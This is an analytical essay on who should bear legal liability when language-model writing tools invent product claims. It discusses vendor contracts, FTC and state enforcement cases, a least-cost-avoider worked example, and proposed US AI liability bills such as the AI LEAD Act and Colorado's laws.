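A vendor that promises customers accurate copy takes on a risk that the developer's terms don't let it pass on. It may still accept that risk to win a large customer, which should ask for terms that standard contracts rarely include, such as a higher liability cap for false claims, notice when the vendor changes the underlying model, and access to the vendor's records if a regulator asks questions. A small firm can seldom negotiate and has to treat the tool's output as entirely its own risk.

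Contracts bind only the businesses that sign them, so the FTC or a competitor can pursue the detergent maker whatever its vendor has promised. In Britain, a court can strike down an unreasonable exclusion of liability in standard terms between businesses. A vendor generally can't exclude liability for its own fraud, so a disclaimer would not protect a vendor that lied about how its tool works.

### Accuracy claims by vendors and developers

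A vendor needs evidence for objective claims about its own tool, such as "Our software writes fully substantiated green claims". Its safest defence, that it only supplies a tool, does not cover those claims. The FTC set the Rytr order aside but promised to keep pursuing businesses that deceive customers about what their generative AI can do. DLA Piper counts 13 FTC cases over exaggerated claims about AI from 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses.

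Workado's mistake was to advertise results from a different kind of text. The vendor of a green-claims generator would make the same mistake if it quoted a developer's score for summarising news articles, because that score does not measure how often the tool invents figures about detergents when a customer supplies only a product name.

Texas applied its own consumer protection law to a vendor's accuracy claim in 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing, but agreed in a settlement to explain what any such figure in its advertising meant and how it was calculated.

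A customer that relied on a vendor's false accuracy claim may also be able to sue for misrepresentation. The detergent maker should therefore save the vendor's sales pages and emails from the time of purchase, because the vendor probably promised much less in the contract.

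## Who should bear the liability

Under current law and standard contracts, the firm that deploys a language model bears most of the cost of an invented claim. Whether it should depends largely on who could have prevented the claim at the lowest cost.

### The least-cost principle

The economic case for liability is that people take more care when they have to pay for the harm they cause. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of steam trains whose sparks set fire to crops. Banning the trains would stop the fires but also lose the trains' benefits. A railway that has to pay for burned crops can compare that cost with the cost of preventing fires, and keep running if the trains are still worth it.

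When several parties can prevent the same harm, economists tend to favour holding the "least cost avoider" liable, the one that can prevent it most cheaply. In the detergent case, the maker could look for the biodegradability test, the vendor could stop its tool from mentioning tests unless the customer uploads one, and the developer could train its model to produce fewer made-up claims.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell's work on accident law to point out that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any of them that faces no liability will probably do too little. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt proposes considering both who can prevent the harm and who has the resources to compensate victims. These criteria can conflict, because the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost may be a small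 shop with no money.

### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 firms each publish 10,000 machine-written claims. Of these, 2% are unsupported, and each unsupported claim does $100 of harm. A firm can spend $10,000 to check its claims and remove 80% of the unsupported ones. The developer can instead spend $5 million on a better model, which halves the rate of unsupported claims for every firm. These figures are invented for illustration.

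| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Unsupported claims left | Harm left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 200,000 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Firm checks | $10 million | 40,000 | $4 million | $14 million |
| Model improvement | $5 million | 100,000 | $10 million | $15 million |
| Both | $15 million | 20,000 | $2 million | $17 million |

Having the firms check the claims is the cheapest option. Checks by both the firms and the developer prevent the most errors, but the developer's checks would cost $5 million and prevent only $2 million of harm beyond what the firms' checks prevent.

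The ranking is sensitive to these assumptions. If a check costs $12,000, firm checks total $16 million and the improvement alone becomes the cheapest option. The number of firms also matters, because the developer pays for the improvement only once. Even at the original price of a check, the improvement is cheaper than checks when there are more than 1,250 firms, and a popular model has far more business customers than that. More serious harm favours checks because they remove more errors. At $300 of harm per claim, it is worth doing both.

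Whoever can take the cheapest precaution also needs a reason to take it. A firm that pays for all the harm from its claims expects to pay $20,000 if it doesn't check them and $14,000 in total if it does, so it checks. It would still check if checking cost $12,000, although improving the model would then be cheaper overall. The firms could each give the developer $5,000 to improve the model, but 1,000 firms would have to agree, and each would prefer the others to pay. If the developer pays for all the harm instead, it improves the model, but the firms have no financial reason to check.

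### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that somebody discovers every unsupported claim. Buyers can't tell whether a detergent biodegrades, so firms never pay for many of their unsupported claims. If firms pay for only half the harm, a check saves a firm $8,000 but costs $10,000, so firms stop checking. Courts or regulators could double what a firm pays for each claim they catch, but they would need a reasonable estimate of how many they miss.

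Some firms also can't pay for the harm they cause. A firm with $8,000 can't afford the check or compensate buyers for $20,000 of harm, and the threat of a larger bill makes little difference to it. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model to study who should pay for AI fabrications. They note that when firms can't pay, the best allocation of liability changes and regulation in advance may be necessary. A regulator could, for instance, require firms to check their claims or carry insurance before they publish.

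The 80% figure is optimistic in the last row of the table. A better model may remove the errors that checkers find easily and leave the harder ones. The example also ignores false alarms, which in the retailer's case outnumbered the real errors its checker found.

### The deploying firm

The argument for holding the deploying firm liable is that the firm has the evidence, chooses to publish the claim, and profits from it.

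The premise about evidence matters most. The detergent maker can find out that it has no biodegradability test by asking a colleague, while the vendor and the developer would have to ask the maker. Jack Solowey, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, makes a similar argument about financial firms in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He argues that a broker using a general-purpose model can prevent violations more easily than the developer can, because the broker knows its own business and may have a compliance team. He was criticising the FAIRR Act, a Senate bill that would have made AI providers liable for users' securities violations unless the providers had taken reasonable preventive steps.

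The firm's choice to publish matters because a false draft can't mislead shoppers until the firm publishes it. This reasoning applies less well to an AI shopping assistant, since nobody chooses its individual sentences, but the firm did choose to let it answer customers without review.

Profit is a weaker reason to single out the deploying firm, because the vendor and the developer also earn money from the tool. It still matters for incentives, because a firm that kept the profit from extra sales while someone else paid for the damage would publish claims that do more harm than good.

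The main objection is that small firms can't inspect a model. Robert Rodriguez, the majority leader of Colorado's Senate, raised it in a 2025 debate on AI and discrimination, saying that accused businesses may not know everything about the AI system they bought (The Sum & Substance, *Liability provision is newest obstacle for reform of artificial-intelligence regulations*).

Solowey argues that even a user with no legal expertise can usually get advice on one specific activity for less than a provider would spend guarding against every possible violation. This is convincing for a single label, because the product's maker can check the sentence without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. It is less convincing for a small shop with 10,000 generated pages, because the shop can't read them all and has no easy way to tell which tool would have made up fewer claims.

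### The vendor

The vendor designs the workflow, so it can require evidence before the tool produces a claim. For example, the tool could leave a marked gap in the draft in place of "tests show" until the customer uploads a test report. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* objects that current rules expose the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

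Suppose a vendor serving all 1,000 firms spends $3 million on a feature that shows each claim beside the matching document, cutting the cost of a firm's check from $10,000 to $4,000. The total is then $11 million, less than any option in the table. The firms still have to do the checking, so this supports involving the vendor while keeping the firms liable. Liable firms may also be willing to pay for the feature, which would give the vendor a reason to build it even without being liable itself. Vendor liability would help more if the firms can't judge whether the feature works.

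A vendor might object that it can require a customer to upload a document but can't tell whether the document is genuine or even about the right product. The law could allow for this by making the vendor responsible only for ensuring that a document has been supplied. The vendor would be liable if its tool mentioned a test when the customer had supplied no report, and the customer would be liable if it had supplied the wrong one.

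Another objection is that liability will restrict useful tools. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, warned in the Rytr case against turning "honest innovators into lawbreakers", quoted in Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025). Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said that condemning a technology because it could be misused was inconsistent with the law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

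These are better arguments against banning a tool than against making its vendor pay for some of the harm, because a vendor that pays can keep selling, like the railway. They also concern customers who misuse a tool, and an employee who asks for an ordinary product description and receives an invented test result hasn't misused it.

### The developer

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion argues that designing a product to withstand user error is often efficient, because one central change saves all the users from having to be constantly careful. The contributor makes an exception for malice, since users can very easily avoid their own bad intentions. On this view, the developer should be liable when its model invents a test in reply to an innocent request, but a firm that asks for greenwashing should be liable for the result.

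Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want to let people sue AI developers directly. Durbin said their bill, the AI LEAD Act, would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends, with qualifications, holding developers of general-purpose models liable for negligence, though he mainly discusses physical injury.

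Developers reply that they don't know the facts. In the Colorado debate, Adams Price, chairman of the Colorado Technology Association's board, said that a developer has no relationship with the consumer and can't see how customers use its system. He accepted that someone should be liable but didn't think both developer and deployer should be.

A developer doesn't need to know whether a detergent biodegrades in order to train its model not to mention tests the user hasn't supplied. Only this kind of improvement helps with substantiation, because a firm that publishes a model's correct guess still has no evidence for it.

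The cost could also be very large. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Solowey quotes, thinks that full liability for every kind of output "would probably bankrupt" AI providers. Solowey adds that claimants would pursue a rich developer even when the user was plainly responsible. A negligence rule would address much of this concern, because the developer would pay only if it had failed to take a precaution worth its cost. In the worked example, a developer under full liability pays $15 million even after improving its model. Under a negligence rule that required the improvement, it would pay only the $5 million cost of making it.

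### When customers can't see a model's accuracy

De Chiara and colleagues consider a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who decides whether to act on a model's answer. The answer is either reliable, and therefore correct, or a hallucination that is no better than a coin toss. The professional can pay to check it, which exposes some but not all hallucinations. The developer can invest in accuracy, but customers can't see how much it invests.

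If the professional is liable, they check the model's answers whenever checking is worthwhile, but the developer has no reason to improve the model because customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests in improving the model, though less than would be ideal, and the professional may act on answers without checking them.

Making the user liable is better only if it leads the user to check the model's answers. Once models are so accurate that even a liable user wouldn't check them, making the developer liable always gives a better result. In the paper's main example, a liable user checks the model if it is right between about 14% and 89% of the time. Below that range, the user takes the safe option whatever the model answers, and above it, the user trusts the model without checking. Developer liability becomes the better rule when the model's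 reliability is still somewhat below 89%.

Better checking by users doesn't necessarily make the whole system more accurate. De Chiara and colleagues find that a liable developer may invest less if it expects users to catch more of its mistakes.

Product claims differ from medical diagnoses in ways that favour holding the deploying firm liable. Comparing a sentence with a test report usually takes little work. An advertiser would also need evidence for its claims even if the model were nearly always right, whereas a diagnosis from such a model would need no separate check.

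The paper also implies a way to improve models without changing who is liable. If customers could see how accurate each model was, they would pay more for more accurate ones, and user liability would then give developers the right incentive to invest in accuracy. A law could require developers to publish how often their models invent facts in tasks such as writing product descriptions. The EU's AI Act doesn't require this for ordinary copywriting tools.

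### Shared liability and rights of recovery

Rodriguez proposed in August 2025 to make developers and deployers jointly and severally liable under Colorado's discrimination and consumer protection laws. A victim could have recovered the full amount from either, and whichever paid could then have recovered the other's share. This protects victims when one business is bankrupt or hard to sue. The developer would have shared liability if, for example, the deployer had used the system for its advertised purpose. Business groups objected, and Rodriguez withdrew the amendment to continue negotiating.

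A fixed split can be worse than putting all the liability on one side. If the firms in the worked example bear 55% of the harm and the developer bears 45%, a $10,000 check saves each firm only $8,800, and a $5 million improvement saves the developer only $4.5 million. The firms therefore skip the check, the developer skips the improvement, and the total returns to $20 million. De Chiara and colleagues expect a split to bring some of the benefits of each rule. That is plausible when a business can spend slightly more to take slightly more care, but not when it must either pay for the whole precaution or do nothing.

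Dividing liability by fault avoids this problem, because a business can reduce its share by taking worthwhile precautions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which replaced the state's earlier AI law, uses this approach for discrimination by automated systems in important decisions about people. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Neither business can use a contract to shift liability for its own part in the discrimination to the other. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law does not cover advertising and marketing, so for product claims it is only a model that other legislators could copy.

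The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill from Durbin and Hawley, would make developers primarily liable for harm, including financial harm, that results from careless design or inadequate warnings. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. It would also be liable in place of a developer that was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, but could then try to recover the money. The bill would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which might include the usual cap of 12 months' fees.

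Under that bill, a detergent maker that used its writing tool as intended could ask the court to drop it from a buyer's suit over the invented 28-day test, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. The vendor would probably count as a developer too, since the definition covers anyone who designs or produces an AI system. The maker would then have less reason to check whether the test exists, although it could do so more easily than anyone else. The FTC could still act against the maker, because the dismissal rule applies only to suits under the bill.

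Other American proposals vary in how they divide responsibility:

- A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would require both developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill from State Senator Rachel Ventura, resembles the AI LEAD Act.
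- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by AI agents, as Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).
- Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable, but only for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

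Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and are preparing bills on AI companies' liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### Liability based on knowledge

Ferguson's test in the Rytr case was whether the tool's vendor knew or had reason to know of the misuse. This test fits the least-cost principle better than it may seem. Before anyone complains, a vendor would have to investigate thousands of customers to find one false claim. Once a competitor has sent the vendor proof that the detergent maker has no test to support its claim, the vendor can block that claim at almost no cost.

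A knowledge rule rewards ignorance. Kolt describes a similar danger in applying agency law to AI, where operators could escape liability by failing to control their systems. To stay ignorant, a vendor could delete its customers' drafts and make itself hard to contact. Legislators could counter this by requiring vendors to accept complaints and treating them as informed once a complaint arrives.

A knowledge rule suits toolmakers much better than deploying firms, which could protect themselves by publishing their drafts unread.

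### A safe harbour for documented checks

A safe harbour would protect a firm from penalties if it could prove that it had checked its claims properly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) similarly presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it had followed a list of steps. The state's 2026 law dropped the duty of care and the impact assessments that went with the earlier safe harbour, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

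For product claims, the firm could be required to keep a dated record that matches each claim to a document. A firm that kept this record would still have to withdraw an unsupported claim, but wouldn't be fined for it. Canada's due diligence defence works in much the same way. The protection would give firms more reason to keep logs.

A safe harbour can lead firms to check too much. In the worked example, a firm that checks would escape the whole $20,000 bill, so it would pay up to $20,000 for a check that prevents only $16,000 of harm. De Chiara and colleagues find the same tendency under a rule that makes the developer pay whenever the user has checked, but that rule at least compensates the victims. Under a plain safe harbour, the buyers would bear the remaining $4 million of harm.

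Firms might also buy the cheapest checker available and file its reports unread. To prevent this, the law could protect only firms whose checks catch a set share of planted errors. It should also deny protection for any claim that a manager published after the checker flagged it.
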